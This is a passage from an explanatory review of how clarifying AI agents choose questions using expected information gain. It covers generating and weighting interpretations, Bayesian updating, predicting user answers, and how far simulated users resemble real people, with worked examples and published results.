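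Ten interpretations can be enough. Suppose the agent draws ten at random from what users want. A question that divides users exactly in half has an 89% chance of splitting the ten 7 to 3 or more evenly, which scores at least 0.88 bits. A question that singles out one user in ten has only a 7% chance of doing so. The agent can therefore usually tell a good question from a poor one, and confusing two good questions does little harm.

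In practice, the agent's list of candidates isn't a random sample, so a question might divide that list well but do badly on possibilities outside it. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this with a separate list of 500 animals. The agent, running on GPT-3.5-turbo, chose its questions using only 20 animals that it had generated. They counted how many of the 500 still fitted the answers after each of the first six turns. The scored questions narrowed the list of 500 faster than questions the model chose without scoring, so their advantage extended beyond the 20 animals.

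Finding every interpretation takes a larger sample than ranking questions does. An interpretation held by one user in twenty would be missing from 60% of random samples of 10 and 21% of samples of 30. But the full list is often short. In the two datasets that Saparina and Lapata used for training, ambiguous questions averaged 2.2 and 2.3 valid answers, and none had more than four. General-knowledge questions can have many more interpretations. In the AmbigQA dataset, about 7% have more than five, and the maximum is 41.

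### Training a model to list interpretations

Saparina and Lapata train a model to list the possible interpretations of a question. The model receives the question and either a passage of text or a description of a database, reasons about how the question could be understood, and writes up to five interpretations with an answer to each. The training data contain only the valid answers, which are easier to collect than written interpretations because annotators who read a question differently give different answers.

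The model is trained with reinforcement learning. It makes many attempts at each question and learns to favour the kinds that earn a high reward. For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, the share of the valid answers that the attempt includes. For a clear question, it is precision, the share of the attempt's answers that are correct, so inventing extra readings lowers the reward. Repeating an answer to an ambiguous question doesn't change the reward unless the repeat displaces another valid answer. This may be why the model wrote the same film query in four ways.

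The strictest measure in the experiments is full coverage, the percentage of ambiguous questions for which a model gives every valid answer. The table shows results for three datasets. The model was not trained on the last one, which uses real databases with more complex structures.

| Model | Questions about passages | Database queries | Database queries, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompting only | 45.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
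| Qwen3-235B, prompting only | 45.5 | 18.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to copy correct outputs | 20.3 | 58.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.0 | 74.1 | 49.1 |

The small model's training transferred to new databases, while training by copying correct outputs did not. But its lead over the much larger Qwen3-235B shrank from 56 points on the familiar dataset to 11 on the new one, so part of its advantage probably came from learning the conventions of the training data.

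In a later revision, Saparina and Lapata also tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on the familiar database queries. Its full coverage was 16.0% at the highest reasoning setting and 8.4% at the lowest. A query counted as correct only if it returned exactly the expected results, which favours models trained on the dataset. However, GPT-5.4 found the correct query for 82% of the clear requests, so unfamiliarity with the dataset's conventions is unlikely to explain most of its failures on the ambiguous ones.

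The trained model also finds ambiguity where there is none. On clear questions about passages, only 41% of its answers matched the correct one. An agent that relied on these lists would sometimes ask the user to choose between interpretations no one would intend.

Another experiment tested whether better interpretations lead to better clarification. Qwen3-4B wrote a clarifying question for each ambiguous database request, a larger model listed the replies that users might give, and Qwen3-4B wrote a query for each reply. The queries achieved full coverage for 8.4% of the requests when Qwen3-4B had no list of interpretations, 6.1% when it had its own untrained interpretations (a difference of only three requests), and 59.5% when it had the trained model's interpretations. This increase can't be attributed entirely to better questions, because each interpretation came with a finished query that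 Qwen3-4B could copy.

### Building the set from a tool's parameters

An agent that acts through tools may be able to list the candidate interpretations from a tool's schema, without needing a language model to generate them. A tool usually comes with a schema, which formally describes its parameters and the values each one accepts. The function that removes duplicate customers has three parameters with two possible values each, so combining them gives all eight interpretations with no repeats. If the user has already asked to keep the newest record, the agent can fix that parameter, which leaves four.

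According to *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), SAGE-Agent (Suri and colleagues, 2026) models uncertainty over tool parameters to find informative questions, and penalises redundant ones.

The number of interpretations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with three possible values each give 59,049 interpretations. An agent can avoid listing them all by keeping separate probabilities for each parameter, but this assumes that the choices are independent. They may not be, since a user who wants to merge all the fields may care less about which record to keep. Some parameters, such as a file name or the text of a message, have no fixed list of values, so a language model still has to suggest them. A schema also covers only what the tool can do, which may not include what the user wants.

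*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes tool-using agents that infer the user's goal as they work, taking into account the state of the tools and the results of running them, rather than starting from predefined targets. In the customer example, such an agent might try to read the address column and find that the spreadsheet doesn't have one. That would rule out interpretations 5 to 8 without asking the user anything.

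## Weighting the interpretations and updating them after an answer

In the customer example, every interpretation starts with a probability of one in eight. An agent may have reason to start with unequal probabilities, for example if most people who tidy customer lists match by email. The starting probabilities and the method of updating them after an answer both affect every score the agent calculates.

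### How the weights change the score

Question A, whether to match by email or by name and address, gains 1 bit when the weights are equal. If the agent gives the four email interpretations a combined weight of 0.8, the gain falls to 0.722 bits, and at 0.99 it falls to 0.081 bits. Question C, which record to keep and whether to merge, still gains 2 bits in both cases if the weights within each half stay equal. An overconfident agent therefore asks C, never asks A, and matches by email.

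Overconfidence about a single interpretation can stop the agent from asking anything. If interpretation 1 has a weight of 0.99 and the other seven share the rest, the belief has only 0.109 bits of entropy. No question can have a higher expected gain than that, so an agent that needs a gain of at least 0.2 bits to justify taking the user's time would start work without asking. The agent can't detect the error from the score, because it calculates the score from the same belief. Weights that are too even do less harm, since the agent only asks about something it could have guessed.

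### Where the weights can come from

Equal weights require only the list of interpretations. Weights can also come from the language model's own probabilities, the confidence estimates it outputs when prompted, or records of what earlier users wanted.

A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent can use these probabilities to weight descriptions of what the user might want, but they depend on wording as well as meaning. If each additional token has a probability of 0.8, a description that is five tokens longer than another gets about a third of its weight, even if users want both things equally often.

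To avoid the problem of length, the agent can label the interpretations A to H and read the probability the model gives to each letter. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) repeats the query with the options rotated until each has occupied every position, then combines the results. This takes eight queries for eight interpretations.

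The agent can also ask the model for percentages, but these may not be consistent probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) check for this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, and a winning ticket on either outcome returns 1. A bettor who used those probabilities as prices would pay 1.10 for both tickets and get back only 1. An agent can easily get percentages like these if it asks about each interpretation in a separate conversation. Rescaling them to add up to 100% fixes the total, but some individual percentages may still be wrong.

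Past user data is the only one of these sources that measures what people want. If 160 of the last 200 users who made this request matched by email, the email interpretations get a combined weight of 0.8. Samanta and colleagues use a richer version for film ratings, fitting four types of user to a public dataset and giving each type a starting probability. But if an earlier agent always matched by email and few users noticed the missing spouses, the log would overstate how many users wanted email matching. There is also no log for a new kind of request.

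### Equal weights against the model's own

Kobalczyk and colleagues found that equal weights clearly beat sequence probabilities in their animal-guessing game. They played five games for each of 15 target animals and allowed ten questions per game. In both versions, the agent generated 20 animals each turn and scored five candidate questions against them, so only the weights differed. After each answer, the experimenters had the model list ten animals in order of likelihood and recorded how high the target ranked.

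Kobalczyk and colleagues use equal weights, which they explain by splitting a user's preferences into two parts. The first is whether a solution meets the stated requirements, which has a right answer that the user and the model can agree on. The second is which of the acceptable solutions this user prefers, and there the model's tendencies may differ from the user's. They rely only on the first part. Choudhury and colleagues also use equal weights, because they found the model's own probabilities heavily concentrated on a few possibilities.

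An agent can also count the same preference twice if it weights sampled interpretations by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives email a probability of 0.8, and eight of ten interpretations drawn independently from it match by email. Weighting the draws equally already gives email a weight of 0.8. If the agent also weights each draw by its probability, the weight on email rises to 0.94, which reduces question A's gain from 0.722 bits to 0.323. An agent that removes repeats first doesn't have this problem, because each interpretation then appears once.

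The case against equal weights is that they discard knowledge of what users usually want. Suppose 95% of users want the fields merged, but users divide evenly over which record to keep. With equal weights, a question about either choice has an expected gain of 1 bit, so the agent may well ask about merging. With accurate weights, the merging question's expected gain is only 0.286 bits, so the agent asks about the record instead. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe a rival school of thought that would train models on the general population's preferences and let them fill in missing details. They accept that this works for users with typical preferences but point out that it fails the others.

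Guessing games can't settle this disagreement. The 15 animals were chosen arbitrarily, and Choudhury and colleagues deliberately mixed common targets with obscure ones in their sets. Knowing what people usually have in mind helps less in these games than it would with real requests, where the common readings come up more often.

Equal weights also favour whichever kind of interpretation the agent divides most finely, even after it has removed repeats. If it splits each email interpretation in two, according to whether capital letters matter, the combined weight of the email interpretations rises from a half to two thirds.

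A compromise is to take a weighted average of the model's estimate and equal weights. If the model puts 0.99 on email, the agent could count that estimate for 80% of the average and equal weights for 20%. The weight on email would be 0.892, and the expected gain from question A would be 0.494 bits instead of 0.081. This keeps most of the model's information but makes the agent more likely to check it.

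### Three ways to update

Once the user has answered, the agent can change its belief in three ways:

- It can put the conversation in the prompt and have the model produce new interpretations or new probabilities.
- It can delete the interpretations that the answer contradicts and share the weight among the rest.
- It can apply Bayes' rule, using the answer model's probability of that answer under each interpretation.

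Updating through the prompt takes little work and can use anything the user says, even if it doesn't answer a question on the agent's list. Deleting interpretations that conflict with an answer gives the same result as Bayes' rule when users never make mistakes and each interpretation determines the answer, but a different result when an answer is wrong.

Suppose the user wants interpretation 7, which matches by name and address, but misreads question A and replies "email". Deleting the interpretations that conflict with this answer removes 5 to 8, including the correct one. With a 10% error rate in the answer model, Bayes' rule instead leaves those four with a combined weight of 10%, or 2.5% each. The agent might later ask whether a married couple who share an email address are one customer. The user says no, which contradicts the earlier answer. If this answer also has an independent 10%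 chance of being wrong, the two answers cancel out exactly.

| Answers so far | Weight on 5 to 8 with deletion | Weight on 5 to 8 with Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Email", by mistake | 0 | 0.1 |
| One answer against email | No interpretations left | 0.5 |
| Another answer against email | No interpretations left | 0.9 |

Deleting interpretations that conflict with an answer at least reveals a problem when none are left. But if the agent never returns to the subject, it keeps using the wrong definition with no sign of a mistake. This risk grows as the conversation continues. At a 10% error rate, three answers have a 27% chance of including at least one mistake.

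Under Bayes' rule, the agent doesn't have to double-check every answer. After the reply "email", asking A again would gain 0.211 bits, while C would still gain 2, so the agent moves on and returns to A only if it has no better question. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a user who misread the question once will probably misread it again if the wording is the same. A second check should therefore take a different form, such as the example of the couple.

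Deletion also ignores differences among the interpretations that remain. With the threshold of 0.2 that Choudhury and colleagues use, an interpretation under which the user's answer had a probability of 0.25 stays on the list with the same weight as one under which it had a probability of 0.95. If the two started with equal weight, Bayes' rule would make the second nearly four times as likely as the first.

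Choudhury and colleagues generate interpretations from the conversation and then filter them, an approach they describe as between prompt-based and Bayesian updating. They consider a full Bayesian update impractical because it would need too many model calls. Bayes' rule also only shifts weight among interpretations already on the list, so an agent that starts with 15 of many possible animals needs some way to add others.

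The agent should also use Bayes' rule to update on the reply, because expected information gain, calculated from the answer model, assumes that it will. With a 10% error rate, an answer to question A should lower entropy by 0.531 bits. An agent that deletes half the list lowers it by 1 bit, and the extra 0.469 bits is unwarranted confidence.

### Scoring questions with poor beliefs

When Choudhury and colleagues removed filtering in the 20 Questions test, the agent relied only on the prompt to keep its beliefs consistent. Direct prompting also relies on the model's own reading of the conversation, so comparing the two shows the effect of scoring questions against unchecked beliefs. With GPT-4o, scoring succeeded less often than direct prompting on Animals (25% against 45%) and Things (19% against 34%). It did 7 points better on Celebrities, but that difference could be chance. Across all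 six models, scoring with unchecked beliefs did worse than direct prompting in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and set. The exceptions include all three sets for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model at direct prompting.

The customer list suggests why asking a question with a good score can make things worse. Suppose the user has answered "email", but the model's next list contains four email interpretations and four that match by name and address. Because the score depends only on the list, Question A again gains 1 bit for splitting it evenly, and the agent has reason to repeat a question the user has already answered. A model that writes its next question directly can take that answer into account.

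### Does a language model update like a Bayesian?

These failures are consistent with a more general finding in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which tested whether models follow Bayesian principles when they learn from examples in a prompt (in-context learning). It checked for the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter.

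Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts a 30% chance of heads on the next one. It then generates the next 25 flips itself, predicts the one after those, and repeats this many times from the same 50 flips. The predictions will vary between runs, but their average must stay at 30% because the generated flips contain no information about the coin. If the average drifts, the model's prediction has changed without evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

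The same principle applies to a clarifying agent that simulates the user's answers. Suppose it assigns email a 50% probability and treats both answers to question A as equally likely. Adding a simulated reply of "email" to the prompt raises the probability of email to 95%, while adding the opposite reply lowers it to 25%. The average is 60%, 10 points above the original probability, because the simulation itself has shifted the estimate. A score based on those two probabilities therefore no longer measures how much the user's answer is expected to reduce uncertainty.

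Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on simulated data. Most models kept the property when they extended a sequence of 50 coin flips by 25, but GPT-4 broke it for two of the three coins. Violations were more common when the models added 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated from the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test written in words, about whether patients had a symptom and a disease. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would as data accumulated, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data.

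This evidence is only indirectly relevant to clarification. Each test used repeated observations of one kind, whereas a good questioner asks about something different each time. The models are also old, and later results are mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely changes in models' probabilities followed Bayes' theorem across five model families, and found that larger and more capable models were more consistent. These models had only been pre-trained, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

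Samanta and colleagues found that larger models don't reliably update by the right amount. They showed seven open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 coin flips one at a time. The models usually updated in the right direction, but the smaller ones updated too little and the larger ones often updated too much. In the film task, larger models were better at working out a user's type from ratings, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the user's next rating. The exact Bayesian reference had more detailed information than the models in that task, so some gap between their results was inevitable.

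Conversation can also distort how models update their beliefs. Smaller models could reach visibly different beliefs from the same coin flips depending on whether the flips arrived together or over many turns. Talking with a person involved in a social conflict biased models' judgments towards that person, compared with reading the same evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that approximately Bayesian updating deteriorates over long interactions. The correlation between the changes in models' internal beliefs and the correct changes fell below half its initial value by the tenth round of simple games and by the third turn of more complex ones.

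Filbry and colleagues give the strongest reason to think the problem may be temporary. They built on Choudhury and colleagues' 20 Questions set-up and added ProteinWorld, a simulation in which a model runs experiments to classify invented proteins. Models that answered without reasoning first generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler version and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated probabilities that have no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the external procedures now used to update beliefs may become unnecessary.

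This would take care of the arithmetic, but a clarifying agent also has to estimate how often a user who wants interpretation 7 will reply "email", and nobody can tell it the true figure. In ProteinWorld, the experimenters set the starting probabilities and the rules that link each protein to its measurements, so a correct answer exists. If a clarifying agent's estimate is poor, its updated belief will be inaccurate even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

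### Keeping the belief outside the language model

Another option is to let a conventional statistical model hold the belief and use the language model only for language. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built such a system, called OPEN, to learn which news articles a person would like to read. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 names ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
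2. The statistical model gives each feature an unknown weight that describes how much this user likes or dislikes it.
3. It considers questions that ask the user to choose between two options, each with two of the ten features, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen comparison into an ordinary question with two example articles.
5. The statistical model updates the weights with Bayes' rule after the user chooses.

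The ranking affects only how variable each weight is in the starting belief. A higher rank makes a weight more variable, which means that users are likely to differ more on that feature. Every weight still starts with an average of zero, so no one is assumed to like science. The agent can therefore use the language model's general knowledge to choose useful questions without prejudging the answers.

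The answer model is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices. Each option's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. An unexpected choice therefore changes how likely each interpretation is but doesn't rule any of them out.

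No simple formula gives the exact updated belief, so OPEN represents it with a large sample of possible users, each with a set of weights. After an answer, it gives more influence to the simulated users who would probably have made the same choice, fits a bell curve to the reweighted sample and draws a new sample from that curve. Ten features allow 990 comparisons, which OPEN can score by arithmetic without calling the language model.

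Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. The statistical model, given the answers to OPEN's questions, predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from reading the conversation. OPEN's questions were also more useful than comparisons GPT-4 wrote alone. People who saw the raw features instead of ordinary questions expressed their preferences much less accurately.

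Open-ended questions were a partial exception. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of comparison, although the full OPEN system still performed better. OPEN couldn't use answers to open-ended questions because its formula only handles choices between two options. The study covered one subject and one language model, and a current model might well predict better from the conversation than GPT-4 did.

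*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) keeps an external belief about how much the user is likely to want each item in a catalogue, while letting users answer in their own words. After each exchange, the system compares the question and answer with every item's description, using a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. It then uses the model's scores in a Bayesian update of the belief. The system chooses what to ask about by balancing items the user probably likes against items it knows little about, so information gain is not its only aim.

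Choudhury and colleagues consider an external model a good choice for well-bounded problems that already have a suitable statistical form, but expect it to be difficult when the set of possibilities is large and complex. The customer list is an easy case because the belief is a table of eight numbers that ordinary code can update. A request to "make this report more persuasive" has no such table, and if the language model doesn't name a feature at the start, the belief won't include it no matter how many questions the agent asks.

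## Simulating how the user would answer

The answer model predicts how a user would reply under each interpretation. In most experiments, a user simulator, which is a second language model given the true intent, then replies in place of a real user.

### Two roles for a language model

The agent uses its answer model to answer each candidate question once for every interpretation. The user simulator stands in for a person during the experiment and replies only once, based on the one intent it has been given. When the agent is deployed, a person replaces the simulator, but the agent keeps its answer model. If the answer model is inaccurate, the agent chooses worse questions and misreads the replies, whereas an inaccurate simulator makes the experiment a poor guide to how the agent would do with people.

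If the same language model plays both the agent and the simulated user, the experiment can hide the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent asks "Should I keep the first record in each group?" and means the oldest, but the customer list has the newest records at the top. Some people who want the newest record would take "first" to mean the top row and answer "yes". A model that interprets "first" as "oldest" in both roles predicts that these users will answer "no", then gives that same answer when it simulates them. The experiment therefore counts the question as clear and the answer as correct.

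Factual errors cancel in the same way when the simulator and the agent use the same model. Suppose that model wrongly answers "no" when asked whether platypuses lay eggs. If the hidden animal is a platypus, the simulator answers "no", and the agent keeps "platypus" on its list because its answer model makes the same mistake. A person who correctly answered "yes" would cause the agent to discard the right animal. Choudhury and colleagues hide the questioner's prompts from the simulator, but this doesn't remove the errors that two copies of one model share.

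### Four ways to predict an answer

The simplest method is to ask the model for one answer to each question under each interpretation. In the animal-guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues check five questions against 20 animals every turn, which takes 100 answers. Their prompt has the model criticise its own answers, because a wrong answer puts an animal in the wrong group and distorts the score.

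A single call per question can instead sort the whole list, however long it is. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to medical diagnosis, technical troubleshooting and 20 Questions. The model receives the conversation, the remaining possibilities and a question, and divides the possibilities into those that imply a "yes" and those that imply a "no". Every possibility has to go into exactly one group, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A patient without a fever may still have COVID-19, so a "no" to a question about fever should make the disease less likely without ruling it out.

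The agent can also read probabilities from the model's token scores. It puts one interpretation and the question in the prompt, then looks up how probable each permitted reply is as the next token. If "email" has 0.72 and "name" has 0.08, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1. This works best when each reply is a single token, so Choudhury and colleagues' film questions have five options labelled A to E. Option E is always "none of the above", so the simulated user doesn't have to choose an answer that doesn't fit. The agent needs a different method for answers it can't list in advance.

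When the interpretations are programs, the agent can run each one on a test input and use its output as the predicted answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe this as nearly noiseless, though a user asked what should happen to the married couple in the customer list could still misunderstand the question.

The table compares the cost of predicting the answers to 15 questions under 15 interpretations.

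| Method | Language model calls | Can express an uncertain answer |
|---|---|---|
| One written answer per pair | 225 | No |
| One call sorts the list | 15 | No |
| Token scores | 225 | Yes |
| Running programs | 0 (225 program runs) | No |

### Why probabilities give steadier scores than samples

An agent without access to token scores can ask the model the same question several times and count the replies. This adds random error and makes useless questions look informative. Question D, which asks whether the list is for a newsletter, is equally likely to get a yes or a no under all eight interpretations, so its true expected information gain is zero. If the agent samples two replies for each interpretation, the two replies agree half the time by chance, and the agent then concludes that the interpretation determines the answer. The table gives the score D would receive on average.

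| Replies sampled per interpretation | Average score for question D (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.07 |
| Token scores | 0 |

Sampling ten replies per interpretation takes 80 calls for a single question and still leaves some error, while token scores give the exact figure in eight calls. Choudhury and colleagues justify using token scores with the Rao-Blackwell theorem, which implies here that an estimate calculated from the probabilities varies less than one calculated from samples.

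A steadier score can still be wrong. If the model gives "email" a probability of 0.99 when only 70% of users with that interpretation would say it, the token scores will have the same error every time.

### Two orders of simulation

An agent can simulate an exchange in two orders. It can choose an interpretation first and then predict the user's answer, as in all the methods above. Or it can predict the answer from the conversation so far, add that answer to the prompt, and have the model work out the interpretation again. A language model gives different joint probabilities for the interpretation and answer depending on the order.

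Suppose the agent considers question A, which asks whether to match by email or by name and address. In the first order, it gives each kind of matching a probability of one half, and under the answer model one user in ten replies wrongly. In the second order, the model predicts a 70% chance of the reply "email". It gives email matching a probability of 98% after that reply, and name-and-address matching a probability of 90% after the other reply.

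| What the user wants | Reply | Interpretation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | "Email" | 0.45 | 0.686 |
| Email | "Name and address" | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Name and address | "Email" | 0.05 | 0.014 |
| Name and address | "Name and address" | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The first order gives question A an expected gain of 0.531 bits and the second gives 0.621. The second order also changes the agent's starting belief, because the rows for email add up to a probability of 0.716 before the user has said anything, compared with 0.5 in the first order. Another candidate question could imply a different starting probability, so the agent would be comparing questions against different beliefs. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a valid experimental design needs a belief that doesn't depend on which question comes next.

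In their 20 Questions test, the second order cut GPT-4o's success on Animals from 93% to 70%. The first order did better in all 18 combinations of model and target set, by 28.5 points on average. The smallest gap was 12 points, for Mistral-Large on Animals and Things. In four combinations, the second order did worse than direct prompting.

The second order is also much slower. For each possible answer to each question, the agent has to generate interpretations and then calculate the probability of each one's full text under every answer. This is why the Animals run with Qwen2.5-72B took about 41 hours instead of 2.5. Choudhury and colleagues didn't attempt it for film tastes, where each interpretation is a paragraph.

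Part of the gap in accuracy may come from how the agent updates its belief. The first order assumes that the agent applies Bayes' rule to the reply, and the second assumes that it adds the reply to the prompt and lets the model reconsider. In both versions of the test, the agent filtered its interpretations against the answers, which Choudhury and colleagues consider closer to a Bayesian update. An agent that updates only through the prompt might lose less accuracy with the second order, though this kind of updating did badly in the same experiments.

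### Whether the answer model should see the conversation

The answer model can predict a reply from the interpretation and the question alone, or from the earlier exchanges as well. Choudhury and colleagues leave out the earlier exchanges. An interpretation should already contain everything that affects the answer, so the rest of the conversation could only distort the prediction. For instance, a run of "yes" replies could push the model towards predicting another "yes".

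They tested both versions with five models. Each cell gives the percentage of targets identified without the conversation, then with it.

| Model | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88, 85 | 72, 63 | 49, 43 |
| GPT-4o | 93, 86 | 86, 83 | 64, 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63, 67 | 58, 56 | 26, 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79, 80 | 55, 44 | 55, 54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95, 89 | 84, 70 | 62, 61 |

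Leaving the conversation out gave the higher score in 13 of 15 cases, and the average difference was 4.5 points. Choudhury and colleagues describe the version with the conversation as consistently worse, but both Llama models did slightly better with it on Animals. Most of the individual differences, including the 7 points for GPT-4o on Animals, are small enough to be chance, so the main evidence is how many of the cases favor leaving the conversation out.

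The answer model needs the conversation as input when the interpretations leave out something relevant. Suppose the agent listed only two interpretations, "merge the fields" and "delete them", and the user had already asked to match by email. The answer model would need that earlier reply to predict whether this user would treat the married couple as one customer, or the agent could write the matching rule into both interpretations.

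### Training a model to predict answers

A general-purpose language model's simulated answers are guesses about how users would reply. An organisation that has asked many people similar questions can instead train a model on their replies. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, using records of each person's answers to a series of questions, such as a school's past test results.

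They join each person's questions and answers into one long text and train a language model to predict each answer from its question and the exchanges before it. They train the model only to predict answers, so it doesn't learn to write questions. They also shuffle the exchanges, assuming that the order of earlier answers doesn't affect the next one. For a new person, the model simulates replies to each question the agent could ask, and the agent chooses the question expected to leave the least uncertainty.

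Wang and colleagues argue that if a teacher had a student's answers to a very large set of questions, only random variation would remain uncertain. They therefore treat the answers the person hasn't given yet as the unknown, so the method needs no list of interpretations. They score a question by how much its answer would help predict the other answers.

In the customer list example, suppose the records cover 200 users. Of the 160 who matched by email, 120 kept the newest record, but of the 40 who matched by name and address, only 10 did. A new user therefore has a 65% chance of wanting the newest record, which is 0.934 bits of uncertainty. Question A asks how to match records. The chance becomes 75% if the answer is email and 25% if it is name and address, and either leaves 0.811 bits. The question thus gains 0.123 bits about which record to keep, in addition to what it reveals about matching.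 In the eight-interpretation table with equal weights, the two choices are independent, so the answer to one gives no information about the other.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions, opinion polls and student assessment. They report that it consistently chose more informative questions than the alternatives and improved later predictions. The method suits organisations that ask many people the same questions, but it relies on past records, which don't cover unfamiliar requests and may not fit a different group of users.

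### How closely simulated users resemble people

Simulated users are cheap and give repeatable results, so most experiments on clarifying questions use them. However, comparisons with people have found large differences in behaviour.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of simulated and real users. The study used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders for a customer normally played by a language model. It compared 451 people with 31 language models as the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, which always ran on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

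Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators being too cooperative. Real customers revealed details gradually and complained when things went wrong, while simulated ones tended to volunteer information and politely try something else. The table shows how often some of these behaviours appeared when GPT-4o played the customer.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
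| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Uncertainty is the closest of these measures to "I don't know", and the simulators expressed it either too often or too rarely. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of its turns. These figures come from matching words against lists, so they include polite hedging and don't show how often someone was unable to answer. The people were also acting out written instructions, whereas real users may not have decided what they want, so real users could say "I don't know" more often than a role-playing study would find.

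An answer model that allows only "yes" and "no" can't represent the reply "I don't know". Adding it as a third option can also cause problems. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 under every interpretation. Choudhury and colleagues' agent rejects any interpretation under which the user's reply had a probability below 0.2, so this reply would make it reject all of them. Bayes' rule would leave the agent's belief unchanged, because the reply was equally likely under every interpretation.

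Simulated users also draw on knowledge that real users lack. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer more accurately than people and that characters played by language models reveal knowledge they shouldn't have, as well as studies of simulated searchers and school pupils that found a "curse of knowledge", meaning that the model can't set aside information it has. This is a particular concern for clarification experiments because a simulator with a complete description of the user's intent can answer questions that would puzzle a person. Hu and colleagues checked a tenth of their conversations and judged GPT-4's answers reliable, but even a correct answer may be one that few patients could give.

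Results can also depend on which model plays the user. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes RealUserSim, a study that gave several models the same behavioural instructions. The rate of role-play markers in their replies ranged from 0 to 19.4%. Comparing models doesn't show whether one person would give the same answer twice, which must be established before an agent treats a repeated reply as new evidence. Choudhury and colleagues' simulator receives each question without the earlier exchanges, so it can't carry a misunderstanding from one answer to the next, as a person might.

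Neither a stronger model nor a better prompt reliably solves these problems. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except within OpenAI's GPT series. When they rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some behaviours became more human, but its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

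How much this affects the evidence on clarifying questions depends on the task. In 20 Questions, the simulator can't volunteer extra details, so its cooperativeness matters less than its knowledge. In a free conversation, a simulated user that supplies every detail at the start leaves little to clarify, which could hide the advantage of a good question. Simulated users may therefore make a questioning method look either better or worse than it would with real people.

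### Tests with two different models

Choudhury and colleagues partly addressed the problem of shared errors by running some games with different language models as questioner and simulator. Their scored questions still beat direct prompting. In the film experiment, the advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families. The method therefore doesn't depend on the same model asking and answering the questions.

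These tests don't show how well it would work with people. Two language models have learned from much of the same text, so they are likely to agree on whether an animal has feathers and to interpret a question in similar ways. Both simulators also knew the target exactly and tried to answer every question. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the film profiles from the ratings of 200 real users, but a language model answered the questions for those users and graded the recommendations. The study by Handa and colleagues, in which people answered questions about news articles, is closer to real use. But its answer model was a fixed statistical formula, so the study doesn't test whether a language model can predict people's replies.

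Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same. The conversations with people could also test a clarifying agent's answer model. If the model gave the answer "email" a probability of 0.9 in a hundred cases where the person turned out to want email matching, about 90 of those people should have answered "email".

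## Scoring free-form questions whose answers cannot be listed

The agent with the customer list could also ask an open question, E: "What do you need the list for?" The exact formula for expected information gain adds up one term for each possible answer, but nobody can list every possible reply to E.

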